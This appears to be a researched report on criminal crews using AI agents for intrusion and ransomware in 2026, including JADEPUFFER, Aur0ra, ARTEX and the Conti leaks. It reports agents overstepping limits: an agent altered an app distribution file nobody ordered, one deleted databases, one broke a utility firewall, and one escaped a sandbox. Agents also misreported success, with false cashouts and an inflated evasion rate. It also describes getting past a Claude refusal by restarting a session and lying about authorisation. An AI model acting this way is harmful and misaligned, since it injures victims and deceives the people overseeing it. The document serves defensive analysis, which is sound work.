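Outsiders can't easily verify Anthropic's account of the 17 organisations. The report names no victims, and its examples of prompts and ransom notes are simulated. Anthropic shared technical details with partners but did not publish the original conversations. Anthropic also has mixed interests, because the case makes its product look dangerous but also very capable, and ends with Anthropic catching the criminal.

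Still, Anthropic had little to gain by inventing a case in which its product helped extort emergency services. The account became more believable when investigators later found other operators' files, which showed some of the same habits, including falsely claiming authorisation and disabling approvals. The files support the general pattern but don't confirm the number of victims or how much the agent decided for itself.

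The Mexican case has better support. Gambit had the attacker's files, and Anthropic said it had investigated and banned the accounts. Dragos examined some of the same files as Gambit, so its analysis is more a second opinion than a separate source. Gambit had a reason to seek attention, since it had just announced $61 million in funding when the story broke, whereas Dragos's warning about hype goes against its commercial interest.

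Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* describes a similar case. From 25 September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used Cairn, a free platform for running groups of agents, to attack more than 1,200 websites. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched the attacks through the hacker's exposed system and reported break-ins at more than 100 companies. Reuters independently reviewed the activity and identified victims. The home appliance maker SharkNinja and two smaller businesses confirmed break-ins. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" after the incident.

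The hacker's instructions were under 100 Chinese characters long and mostly sketched preferred tactics, which left little room for limits. Successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours. A hundred of them in roughly three weeks would total 2,300 hours, so on average four or five were under way at any moment, not counting failed attempts. One person could not have followed every step. Fagerland had previously assumed such agents would need some supervision, but concluded that they no longer did.

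The companies' replies also suggest that the attacks were less serious than the famous names might imply. SharkNinja said the hacker had reached only a separate site with product support information. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the engine maker Cummins was still investigating a report about a site run by an outside supplier. But the companies have an interest in playing down the damage, and Reuters could not establish how much data the agents had taken.

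## Ransomware crews that use agents

A ransomware attack usually has more stages than the data thefts described so far. The attackers get into a network, move through it, find the data that matters, copy it, encrypt the originals and negotiate a price. In three cases from 2026, criminals gave some or all of this work to agents. A suspected affiliate of The Gentlemen used Claude Code in six intrusions. A crew called Aur0ra let agents move through its victims' networks but left the break-in and the encryption to people. In the third case, JADEPUFFER, an agent seems to have run the whole attack after a person set it up.

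The table shows who controlled each stage, as far as the public evidence goes.

| Stage | The Gentlemen affiliate | Aur0ra | JADEPUFFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Not described | People | A person chose the victim and found the first credentials |
| Movement inside the network | Agent, at the operator's request | Agents, towards goals that people set | Agent |
| Choice of data | Agent ranked the databases when asked | Not described | Agent |
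| Theft | Agent copied data when told to | Not described | Agent claimed to have a copy, with no sign of one |
| Encryption | None reported | People | Agent |
| Negotiation | None reported | The operator agreed a price with at least one victim | Agent wrote the demand |

Cases like these are still uncommon. Sophos' *Fake AI real malware attackers impersonating AI brands* reviews a year of the security firm's casework up to June 2026. Of the 86 cases that staff had tagged for AI, the firm confirmed only 34 as hostile activity involving AI. Its definition seems broad enough to include fake AI websites that spread malware, so fewer than 34 would have involved agents.

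### The affiliate and the firewall

The affiliate's victims in late June included an Australian energy utility and companies in finance, food and manufacturing. According to Help Net Security, Gambit Security linked the operator to The Gentlemen with medium confidence. That link is the main reason to treat the case as ransomware, because the account covers theft but no encryption.

The operator asked Claude questions and gave it orders. At one company, the operator asked which databases mattered most, and Claude picked the live production database and the store of client documents. On request, Claude made compressed copies of databases on two servers, moved one copy to the operator's machine and deleted that copy from the victim's server. The operator decided what to do with the data but relied on Claude to judge its value. An outsider who knew little about the business could hardly have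 checked that judgment.

At another company, Claude refused to continue because it recognised that the system was live and had no confirmation that the owner had agreed to the work. The operator opened a new session, claimed to have permission and repeated the request, and Claude complied. ETN reports that Claude then handled stages of the attack by itself. The refusal was the only check that helped the victim in this case, and it delayed the operator only for the time it took to start again. A new session normally begins without the earlier conversation, so Claude would have had no record of its refusal, and only the provider could have connected the two sessions.

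Claude made its worst reported mistake at the utility, while trying to change the settings of a firewall, a device that controls which traffic may enter and leave a network. When its commands failed, it downloaded the whole configuration, edited it and uploaded the new version. The firewall then became unreachable, and the timing suggests that the edit was the cause. Help Net Security mentions no effect on the energy supply.

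Network engineers guard against this kind of accident by setting a device to restore its old configuration if they lose contact with it. Claude had downloaded the old configuration, but a saved copy is little help once the device is unreachable. It isn't clear whether the operator approved the upload. The operator had a selfish reason to prevent the outage, since it could have cut off their own access and led the utility's staff to investigate. Ordinary quality control might therefore have been enough to avoid it, even without concern for the victim.

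Claude also failed to maintain operational security. It left revealing labels and descriptions of its reconnaissance on victims' systems, which could have exposed the attack.

Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke The Gentlemen* describes leaked chats in which the people who run The Gentlemen and their affiliates share tools, coordinate intrusions and discuss payouts. The group's leaders could have used these chats to set rules for affiliates' agents, but they would have had trouble enforcing them, because an affiliate can run Claude Code on a private machine. Even with the chats, outsiders know little about how affiliates use AI. Sophos' *GOLD SHERWOOD*, a profile of the group, finds signs that affiliates used DeepSeek but doesn't establish how.

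### Aur0ra's division of labour

The ransomware crew Aur0ra has been active since about April 2026 and publishes stolen data on its own website. Sophos, which calls the crew GOLD OGRE, recovered records of its work with Cursor, a commercial coding assistant. The attackers gave agents logins, a route into the network and a goal, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*. The agents mapped the network, searched shared folders and backups for passwords, and moved from computer to computer with little further input. In some networks they gained administrator rights over the system that manages users and computers, and Aur0ra later named three of those victims on its website.

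According to Gambit's findings, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*, the attackers sometimes gave the agent only an aim, such as finding out what rights a user had. At other times they named the tool to use or told the agent to follow an existing plan. It-daily's *AI coding agent as a tool for real attacks* reports that Gambit recovered 28 chat sessions and counted ten victims, or about three sessions per victim.

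Most of the agent's commands failed at first. Some worked after revision, but when a command never worked, the agent could only report what it had tried. These failures may be why people ran the encryption themselves. An agent can often fail and try again while an attack is still hidden. Once the ransomware starts, the victim will soon notice, and the crew may lose its ransom if the launch is botched. A clumsy break-in can likewise waste a stolen password that still works. These explanations are guesses, but in each of them the crew is protecting its own interests.

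One operator told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and to "try other, less noisy, methods and vectors." This was mainly operational security, because repeated guesses tend to set off alarms. It also protected the attack, since a victim who notices an intruder early can prevent the encryption. The operator's wording implied that the agent had already been guessing passwords, so somebody had read its output. This is some of the clearest evidence in the three cases that operators monitored their agents.

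Aur0ra's ransomware also has a built-in limit on what it encrypts. Gambit found a version for servers that run many virtual computers. This version encrypts the virtual computers but skips the server's own system files, so that the server still starts and the victim can read the ransom demand and pay it.

The crew used Anthropic's models almost exclusively at first, then added models from xAI, Moonshot and Cursor itself. Sophos thinks the change may reflect a move from building tools to carrying out attacks. A crew with several suppliers can continue if it loses one. Each supplier may also see only part of the work, though Cursor was probably best placed to see all of it.

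Several firms have studied Aur0ra, but their evidence overlaps because Gambit and CloudSEK apparently worked from the same exposed server. Gambit counted ten victims from April and May, while CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K* counts more than twenty from April to July. Reuters counted at least seven confirmed breaches, according to OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks*. NetNewsLedger's *Exposed Aurora ransomware server reveals AI-assisted attacks, stolen credentials and crypto laundering* (2026) notes that most of the organisations CloudSEK identified had not appeared on any leak site. A count based on those sites would therefore miss them.

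### A laboratory for avoiding detection

Sophos believes with high confidence that GOLD OGRE used AI to test whether its tools could get past security software, then gave its associates similar technology. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes what may be the same testing laboratory, without naming the group. The laboratory's operator used Cursor, had many scripts written in Russian and was linked to ransomware attacks.

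The operator set up one virtual computer with Sophos's security product, one with CrowdStrike's and a third with neither. The third is a sign of competent testing, since a tool that fails there too is probably broken rather than blocked by security software. One AI agent set rules for the others, another ran the tests, and the rest did jobs such as writing documentation and improving operational security. The agents produced nearly 80 modules that tried more than 70 techniques. According to Sophos's *AI Security 2026* (2026), the operation saved every result in version control, which keeps a history of changes, and improved on it in the next round.

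In its laboratory, the crew tested tools before using them and learned from failures. It did this mainly for quality control, because it needed tools that security software wouldn't stop. Avoiding detection also helped the crew's operational security. Sophos doesn't describe any tests of what the tools might damage on a victim's computers.

The agents reported that, after many early failures, their modules got past the security products almost every time. Sophos found that the laboratory's own records don't clearly support this claim, and Sophos doesn't know why. An operator who trusted the agents' summaries could have sent associates tools that didn't work. Sophos says people reviewed the results and directed the process, but they may not have compared the summaries with the records.

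The testing also exposed the operator. To test tools against Sophos's security product, the operator had to run it, and the product sent its alerts to Sophos. Sophos found the operation when an unfamiliar computer appeared in a customer's account and set off alerts about malicious files in a folder named "test".

### Trying new malware on a victim

A crew can also test malware by using it in a real attack. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a backdoor, which IBM named Slopoly, that it found on a server during a ransomware attack in early 2026. The backdoor let the attackers keep access to the server. They belonged to Hive0163, IBM's name for a cluster of criminals who use the Interlock ransomware.

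IBM thinks a language model wrote Slopoly, partly because the code contains extensive comments and an unused function. One comment describes the program as "polymorphic", but it can't rewrite its own code to avoid detection, as polymorphic malware does. IBM calls Slopoly "mediocre at best" and suspects that a less advanced model produced it.

Slopoly still gave the attackers access for more than a week. They had already installed several other backdoors and added this one late in the attack, so IBM compares its use to a live-fire exercise. A trial at that stage would have carried little risk for the crew, which could fall back on its other backdoors if Slopoly failed, though the new program could still have damaged the victim's server. However, IBM could not recover the commands the attackers sent through Slopoly, so they may simply have wanted another way in.

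The DFIR Report describes an April intrusion in which attackers used a new malware framework, TukTuk, before deploying The Gentlemen's ransomware. Another researcher believes AI wrote TukTuk. In both cases, AI seems to have written the malware rather than acted as an agent.

### What JADEPUFFER's agent did alone

Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER the first documented extortion operation that a language model drove from end to end (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER*). The agent got into a server used for building AI applications, searched it for passwords and keys, and then attacked a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, left a ransom note and deleted entire databases. Two minutes after writing the note, it added the exact number of records.

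Clark has good evidence that a model wrote the commands and responded to the results. The agent sent more than 600 distinct pieces of code. Many had comments explaining why it was taking a step, which people seldom write in code they will use once. When a new administrator account didn't work, the agent sent a working repair 31 seconds after the failed login. A person would probably have needed longer just to understand the error.

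The evidence about the operator's part is weaker. Clark could not see the agent's instructions, which might have given one broad goal or listed every stage, so it is impossible to know whether the operator wanted the databases deleted or the agent decided to delete them. ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports that Clark later clarified that a person set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chose the victim. The original report, however, described the origin of the database password as unknown.

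The first server was probably a decoy, because Clark mentions planted text that the agent read and acted on, and the attacker could return to the same server after Sysdig had published its report. The database server apparently belonged to a real organisation, which Sysdig hasn't named. Sysdig saw the attack on it through the code that the agent ran from the first server, so there is no victim's account of the damage.

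### Whether paying would have worked

Paying the ransom probably would not have restored the data, because the agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it. Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the records even by paying. This may be slightly too strong. The agent could evidently read the results of its commands, so the key might survive in a log if the operator kept one.

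Even then, the key would restore only the encrypted records. The agent had also deleted databases after writing in a comment that it had copied them to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a copy. Unless the victim had its own backups, the deleted data was probably lost.

The payment might not have reached the operator either. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example in developers' documentation, so the model could have reproduced it from its training data. The address also belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and somebody moves the money out after every deposit. Clark can't tell whether the operator controls it.

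The operator could have found the problem with the key by rehearsing on their own database, as long as the rehearsal included decrypting the data afterwards. The case shows how an agent can complete every step of an extortion and still leave the criminal with nothing to sell. It doesn't prove that Aur0ra was right to have people handle the encryption, since people also make such mistakes.

### The second version

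*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker returned in July with the same contact address and a better, purpose-built ransomware program. The program targets about 180 file types, including those that store AI model weights. It protects its encryption keys with a built-in public key, so anyone with the matching private key should be able to unlock the files. It can also resume after an interruption without encrypting the same file twice and corrupting it.

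So somebody had fixed the worst defect. The operator may have learned about it from Sysdig's first report, which explained it in detail, or may already have been working on the new program. Victims who paid now had a better chance of getting their files back, and the operator's threat was more convincing. Clark again found no sign that the attacker had stolen any data.

The new program also defaults to a trial mode that only scans for files, and it encrypts them only when explicitly ordered to. The trial could show that the program ran and found files, but not who depended on them. Before the real attack, the agent wrote a script that ran only the trial. A new version 2 minutes and 24 seconds later ran the trial and then the encryption command. This version displayed the trial's result but went on to encrypt regardless. The agent may have read the earlier result before adding the encryption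 step, but the script did not wait for a person to approve it.

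## ARTEX: agents left to run with little supervision

Many of these operators wrote their own harness or adapted a coding agent, but criminals can also download a harness made for breaking into computers. The best documented is ARTEX, which a developer called Autumn-27 published on GitHub on 26 July 2026. It was meant for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. Attackers were using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), and it was the tool used in the self-funding key thefts that Amazon recorded.

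### How ARTEX works

An ARTEX operator types a target and a goal in ordinary language. A model breaks the goal into objectives that the system can verify, planner agents decide what to try, and worker agents try it. A reporter agent then writes up the results. This description comes from Microsoft, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). Microsoft adds that the techniques are old.

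ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator connects it to an outside model such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) describes a dashboard that lets the operator watch the agents, review their findings and step in.

Limits on which systems the agents may target are weaker. An authorised tester must stay within the systems whose owner agreed to the test, and ARTEX lets the tester set these limits as rules. But Shivam reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, warned on 5 November that the software does not technically enforce them. Whether an agent follows them depends on how the user configured it and which model it runs. A firewall that let the agents contact only the agreed addresses would be more reliable, but the user would have to set it up.

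Even a lawful user can lose control of the agents. A security researcher was running ARTEX in an isolated test environment when the agent got out and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company that makes tools for software developers. The researcher deleted the customer data that the agent had taken, and WorkOS accepted that its own security failings had contributed. It then cut its internal tools off from the internet and began using ARTEX to test its own systems, according to Help Net Security. It isn't clear whether ARTEX or the researcher's test environment was at fault. The researcher had tried to contain the agent, which most of the criminals in these cases did not do.

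### The author's withdrawal

On 7 October CrowdStrike reported that an attacker had used ARTEX against South Korean financial companies. The next day the author made the project private, denied any part in the attacks and said the tool was only for authorised testing.

By then GitHub users had made more than 12,000 forks (personal copies) of the project. Many of these users may never have run it, but a single copy is enough to keep it available. Copies also kept uncensored models available after Hugging Face removed the originals. The security company Infrawatch later counted more than 130 variants of ARTEX and saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply in early November, a month after the withdrawal.

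In November the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX and started selling a commercial edition, ARTEX Pro, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

### Ten open databases

On 5 November Check Point Research published a study of ten ARTEX consoles whose operators had left the entire databases open to the internet. IT-Online, a South African technology site, says the databases recorded which models the operators used, what they told the agents to do, and what the agents did by themselves. A victim's logs show only what the agents did, not whether a person was directing them.

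The ten are less than 1% of the live consoles Check Point found, and operators who secured their databases might also supervise their agents more closely. The activity Check Point saw was mostly opportunistic and aimed at making money. Targets included cryptocurrency services, gambling sites and payment companies. Three of the campaigns show fairly clearly what the agents achieved.

| Campaign | Targets | Length | What the agents obtained | What was usable |
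|---|---|---|---|---|
| App certificates | 10 signing services | About two weeks | More than 300 certificates with passwords | 3 certificates |
| Game accounts | 13 account-trading sites | About five days | More than 190,000 sets of credentials | Perhaps 6,000 |
| Cryptocurrency | 292 objectives | Four days | 230 security findings | No money |

### Certificates and game accounts

A code-signing certificate lets its holder approve iPhone apps that don't go through Apple's App Store, and grey-market sellers offer this as a service. Between 14 and 29 October, one operator used two ARTEX consoles to target ten of these sellers, according to *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026), a report by the Polish technology site Spider's Web. Check Point thinks the operator may have wanted to resell the certificates. Grey-market businesses may also be reluctant to call the police, though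 there is no evidence that the operator chose them for that reason.

The agents found the databases where the sellers kept their certificates. They then checked whether each stolen certificate would work, including whether it had expired or Apple had revoked it. Only three, about 1% of the total, passed every check. Shivam says the agents tested the certificates and three passed the researchers' validation checks, but IT-Online says the agents did the validation themselves. The figure of three is less certain if it comes only from the agents, because agents in another campaign reported successes that never happened.

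The operation processed about 36 billion tokens, which Check Point estimates would have cost $700 to $1,500 at DeepSeek's official prices. That is two to four cents per million tokens, or $230 to $500 for each working certificate. On the eight-accelerator server described earlier, 28 busy agents would process about as many tokens in two weeks. Renting that server for two weeks would have cost about $8,000 at $3 per accelerator-hour, so this operator had little financial reason to run a private model.

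In the game campaign, the operator named 13 trading sites for Chinese mobile game accounts and told the agents to get the login details stored there. Some of the sites kept sensitive data in files that anyone on the internet could open. The agents took more than 190,000 sets of credentials for one game, *Honor of Kings*. About 3.3% of a sample still worked, so the researchers estimated that the whole collection contained roughly 6,000 live accounts. Spider's Web reports that the operator gave only the initial instruction.

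Both campaigns show that the number of stolen items can greatly overstate what a criminal has gained. They also show agents doing long, dull work that a person might have abandoned, such as testing 300 certificates for the sake of three.

### Four days of work for nothing

The cryptocurrency campaign was less successful and made the operator no money, although it included some serious break-ins. The agents worked through 292 objectives, produced 400,791 messages and found flaws that let them run their own code on victims' machines or read the victims' databases.

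Some agents reported that they had cashed out, but the operator's wallet showed a balance of zero and no transactions. The agents had sent requests to the victims' payment systems and taken the "success" responses as proof of payment. Such a response may mean only that the server accepted the request.

Looking up the operator's wallet would have exposed the mistake, and it is far simpler than the checks on the certificates. ARTEX is supposed to set objectives that it can verify, but here the agents relied on the victim's response instead. Agents in Aur0ra's testing laboratory similarly claimed a success rate that the laboratory's records didn't clearly support.

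This weakness could help defenders. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends placing false credentials and other tripwires where no legitimate user would go, partly to use up an agent's time and limited number of attempts (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*). An agent that accepts a real payment system's "success" message as true would probably accept one from a decoy too.

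Check Point reports that the agents in this campaign processed 167.5 million tokens, which is only about 420 per message and less than a two-hundredth of the total for the certificate campaign. Agents normally resend much of their history at every step, so the figure may leave out cached input. If it does, the two campaigns' token counts can't be compared.

### An attack that nobody ordered

During the same campaign, an agent looking for a way into the systems behind a particular cryptocurrency wallet found exposed cloud credentials. These allowed changes to the files through which a cryptocurrency service distributed its iPhone app. The agent worked out that it could use this access for a supply-chain attack, reaching the service's customers through an app they trusted. It then altered a file and confirmed that the change had worked.

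The operator had asked for stolen cryptocurrency but had not explicitly told the agent to tamper with anyone's app. The service later restored the original file, and Check Point found no evidence that the operator profited. IT-Online and Spider's Web don't describe malicious code in the altered file, so the change may have done no harm to customers. But the agent could have made a worse change without anyone approving it first. This resembles the attack on the Monterrey water utility's gateway, where Claude also pursued an opportunity that the operator had shown no earlier interest in.

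### What the operators did meanwhile

The operators mostly asked how things were going. The certificate operator's typical questions were "What's the progress?" and "Which one is closest to the goal?" Operators also asked whether the agents had broken into a target yet, and occasionally changed the priorities.

This is monitoring, but only for quality control. An operator who asked which target was closest to the goal would not learn that an agent had crashed a server or altered a stranger's app. The answers also came from the agents, so an operator who relied on them in the cryptocurrency campaign would have believed in thefts that never happened.

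One person could not have read all 400,791 messages, which would take 46 days without sleep at ten seconds each. Someone could have read the 230 findings, which come to fewer than 60 a day, but those are the agents' own conclusions. To learn what the agents were really doing, an operator would have had to compare some of the findings with the underlying records. Check Point's study, as reported, contains no example of an operator doing this.

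It is not entirely clear how much the cryptocurrency operator left the agents alone. IT-Online says the operator gave no further prompts after setting the initial goals. According to Spider's Web, the operator let the agents look for new victims when the first attempts brought in no money, which sounds like a new instruction. Both accounts could be true if Check Point counted this as another goal rather than a prompt. In that case, the operator made at least one decision during the run, which was to give the agents more freedom.

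The price of tokens, which CrowdStrike saw as the main barrier to larger campaigns, doesn't explain the lack of supervision well. Even if a checking agent had doubled the bill for the certificate campaign, the operator would have paid no more than about $3,000 for two weeks. The operator more likely saw no benefit in supervision. At such low token prices, an agent stuck in a loop for days might not cost enough for its operator to notice.

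### When a model refused

Chinese models dominated the ten consoles, and the DeepSeek Flash family appeared most often. Three had American models set up. Check Point saw safeguards interrupt the work only when an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

After a refusal, the Gentlemen affiliate had to open a new session and lie to Claude, whereas an ARTEX operator can keep the harness and connect a different model. Opus 5.5's refusal may still have had some effect, since the operator presumably had a reason for trying it first and had to settle for another model. But it did not protect the victims, because the other model did the work.

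According to the FBI, attackers favour DeepSeek Flash for its capabilities, its low cost and its "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing" (Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026)). The lack of guardrails especially suits ARTEX, which was designed for penetration testing and can present an attack as authorised work. The commands alone give a model little evidence of whether the target system's owner agreed to the test.

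Ten consoles are too few to rank models by how often they refuse. The operators weren't running a controlled comparison, and those who used American models may have given them different tasks.

Check Point based its cost estimate on DeepSeek's official prices, but some operators may have paid less. Censys, an internet-scanning company, found software for pooling or reselling access to models on 43 computers that also ran ARTEX (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Attackers often combine such tools with open models or illegal resellers, according to the magazine's report on the British guidance.

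### How many people use it

Check Point found 2,557 computers that were running an ARTEX console or had run one before, of which 1,608 were live and open to the public. Censys counted 1,465. The last two counts differ by about 10%, which could easily come from scanning on different days or recognising the console in different ways. About 650 of the computers Censys counted were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, so it put the number of distinct-looking deployments at roughly 815. If Check Point's 1,608 includes the same two blocks, excluding them would leave around 960.

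The FBI's figure of more than 1,600 probably comes from Check Point, although The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that the news site The Record credited it to Censys. These totals exclude consoles behind a firewall or on a private network, and ARTEX doesn't need to be reachable from the internet, so the true number is higher. There could be fewer operators than consoles, since the certificate thief used two consoles.

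Some ARTEX users are lawful. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) calls the computers Censys counted "malicious instances", but Censys did not establish that they were malicious. It found that 155 of them (10.6%) also had at least one other tool it classes as a threat. That figure is a poor estimate of the share of users who are criminals. Censys' list of threats includes other penetration-testing software that a professional tester could have been running, such as a scanning tool by ARTEX's own author, and the 155 would not include a criminal who used only ARTEX.

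The servers' locations are also a poor guide to who runs them, because anyone can rent a server in another country. Check Point traced 882 of the live consoles to the United States, 295 to Hong Kong and 103 to China.

### Criminals and governments

The FBI said in an alert on 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August in industries from banking to healthcare. The alert covers both criminals and groups that work for governments, and some of its most striking figures come from the government groups. In the cases Microsoft described, Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, went from a first look at a target to privileged access in under three hours. The same group compromised the backup service ConnectWise Cloud Backup and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. The security company Huntress had identified at least 162 compromised customers,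 according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026), although some reports of the alert describe the sign-in attempts as successful. These figures show what ARTEX can do for a state-aligned group, which may have more skill and money than an ordinary criminal.

The attacks on South Korean banks were probably criminal. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, and thought the attacker was probably one person in China. The attacker got into a loan service at one bank and a mobile system for employees at another, and the FBI says the attacks exposed personal information about some 67,000 people. ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model, and the attacker also used Claude Code and Grok. Like the four groups that CrowdStrike described later in October, this attacker left working files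 in open directories. According to TechRadar, Censys found that the files had been exposed since mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike's report.

South Korean police have also arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The suspects allegedly stole about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX. This is a much larger theft than the bank attacks, but the only source for it is one sentence in iAfrica's report, which doesn't explain how the police found the suspects or what share of the records was stolen using ARTEX.

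Another group, Storm-3358, has used ARTEX against banks and other financial firms since October. *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker, cites Microsoft as saying that the group is based in Cambodia and financially motivated. Infosecurity Magazine lists the same group among those linked to China. Both descriptions could be true, since a group with Chinese connections could work from Cambodia for its own profit.

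Since late August, Google has seen several groups, including extortion crews, use ARTEX. Its researchers call the current use of such tools unsophisticated but effective. On 1 December Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving ARTEX and similar tools at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA did not break the incidents down by tool or by whether criminals or spies were responsible.

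Cheap agents may also change who becomes a victim. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and focused on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automatic scans. Agents cost so little to run that attackers can examine a small organisation's forgotten website as closely as a bank's. The targets in Check Point's study fit this argument, since few skilled attackers would spend two weeks on ten grey-market app sellers.

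### Whether a person is still in the loop

Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group says there is no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Check Point concludes that attacks with ARTEX can run almost entirely on their own once an operator has set the goal.

The disagreement is partly about what "in the loop" means. In every campaign Check Point described, a person chose the goal and could look at the dashboard and intervene. Nambiar is right if that is enough. But if a person must also approve consequential steps, Check Point's records show operators who were out of the loop for days.

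They also had different evidence. Nambiar seems to have been commenting on the campaigns known in October, before Check Point published its study. Google often sees attacks from the victim's side, where it can't see the operator's instructions. Check Point read the instructions, so its account is better evidence about these ten consoles, but it can't show that most operators behave the same way.

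At least one group supervised its agents more closely. CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, had a person direct the agents at key decision points while they attacked more than 200 organisations from a single ARTEX controller. The operator's messages are labelled "human instruction" in the recovered transcripts, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). ARTEX users can therefore direct the agents if they want to. A spy who wants particular information from a particular ministry has more reason to do so than a thief who will take money from anyone.

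But even Vapor Panda's operator could not have approved every command. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person hacking by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds. Approving each one would remove most of the speed that makes the tool attractive. An operator could instead let routine steps run and require approval only for the few that might do lasting damage, such as changing the files of an app that other people rely on. The published accounts of the ten consoles don't mention such a rule.

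## How Conti managed and tested its work

Most of the operators described so far worked alone or in small crews, and few had anyone to check their agents' work. A large ransomware group might do better because it can pay testers. Conti, which operated from late 2019 to May 2022, had dozens of salaried staff, including full-time testers. Its leaked chats are the best public record of how a criminal group manages technology.

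### The archive

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti published a statement of full support for the Russian government. Two days later, a Twitter account called ContiLeaks began publishing the group's internal chats. Check Point Research reported in *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022) that the leaker was allegedly a Ukrainian security researcher, but Cornell, Roughan and colleagues describe the leaker as an apparent insider in *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* (2026).

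*Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) counted 168,624 messages from Conti's Jabber chat server and 88,110 from a second server running Rocket.Chat. Cornell and colleagues used a later copy of the Jabber chats, with 168,740 messages from 450 user names between 21 June 2020 and 2 March 2022. About ten weeks are missing, from mid-November 2020 to late January 2021. One person could use several names, so the 450 names may represent fewer people.

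The chats seem genuine. Gray and colleagues found that the Bitcoin addresses in them fit those already linked to Conti, and that gaps in the record coincide with police action against the group.

Conti reorganised several times in under two years, so an organisation chart drawn from the whole archive can mislead by mixing different arrangements. Cornell and colleagues divided the record into 14-day windows and compared who wrote to whom in each. If the pattern had never changed, the correlation between windows would be 1. The average was 0.21. It rose to 0.43 for windows within the same one of four periods and fell to 0.09 for windows from different periods. The busiest members appeared early in every period, but less active ones kept appearing throughout. Researchers' findings about managers are therefore more reliable than their findings about junior staff.

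### Staff, pay and income

Stern led the group, paid many of the salaries and pestered staff for reports, though he sometimes vanished for days. Mango, a manager under him, handled general problems. Target ran the hacking teams and the physical offices, and Bentley managed testing. Researchers disagree about some other members' roles. Check Point Research describes Buza as the manager of Conti's coders, but Krebs on Security (2022) treats Buza as the representative of Emotet, a malware service that Conti used.

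Mango told Stern that the group had 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 on 30 July. In a budget that Gray and colleagues quote, Mango listed 81 people costing a total of $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each. That fits the usual pay of $1,000 to $2,000 a month that Krebs on Security found. Forum members who saw a Conti advertisement offering $2,000 likened its recruits to galley slaves, though some coders earned $5,000 to $10,000.

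Conti's staff worked five-day weeks in staggered shifts so that someone was always on duty. Managers fined coders for poor work and one person $100 for missing a payment. The fines paid for an employee-of-the-month award worth half a month's salary, which could go to someone who found a new way to deliver malware. Many junior employees burned out and left. Conti also dismissed people in bulk after breaches of its own security.

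The group's income is harder to establish. Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million in ransoms to Conti and $31.2 million in expenses, mostly salaries. Affiliates took part of many ransoms, so the difference isn't Conti's profit. When the researchers could see how a known payment was split, Conti most often kept 20%. They found $57.4 million of the total by looking for such splits. If Conti kept 20% of that and all of the rest, its own income was about $32 million, barely more than its expenses. But the researchers probably missed many payments, since the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis counted $180 million in 2021 alone.

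Conti hired partly through ordinary recruitment sites, and some of its staff didn't know they were working for criminals. The personnel department removed candidates' names from their CVs before managers saw them, and told some applicants that the company made software for penetration testing. A programmer called Zulas probably wrote the control system for Trickbot, which Conti used to manage infected computers. Check Point Research found that he had no idea what the system was for, and that his manager told him it analysed advertising. Stern explained that a coder might work on one module without understanding the whole project, and that Conti offered a pay rise to coders who found out.

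### From coder to attacker

Bentley once described a tester's job to a recruit called Idgo, in a chat that Krebs on Security quotes. A new piece of malware went through five steps:

1. A coder sent the file to a tester.
2. The tester ran it, checked it by a set procedure and reported back to the coder.
3. A "crypter" disguised the code so that security products were less likely to recognise it, without changing what it did.
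4. The tester checked the disguised version and returned it to the crypter if it had faults.
5. The tester issued the finished file to the "partner" who would use it in an attack.

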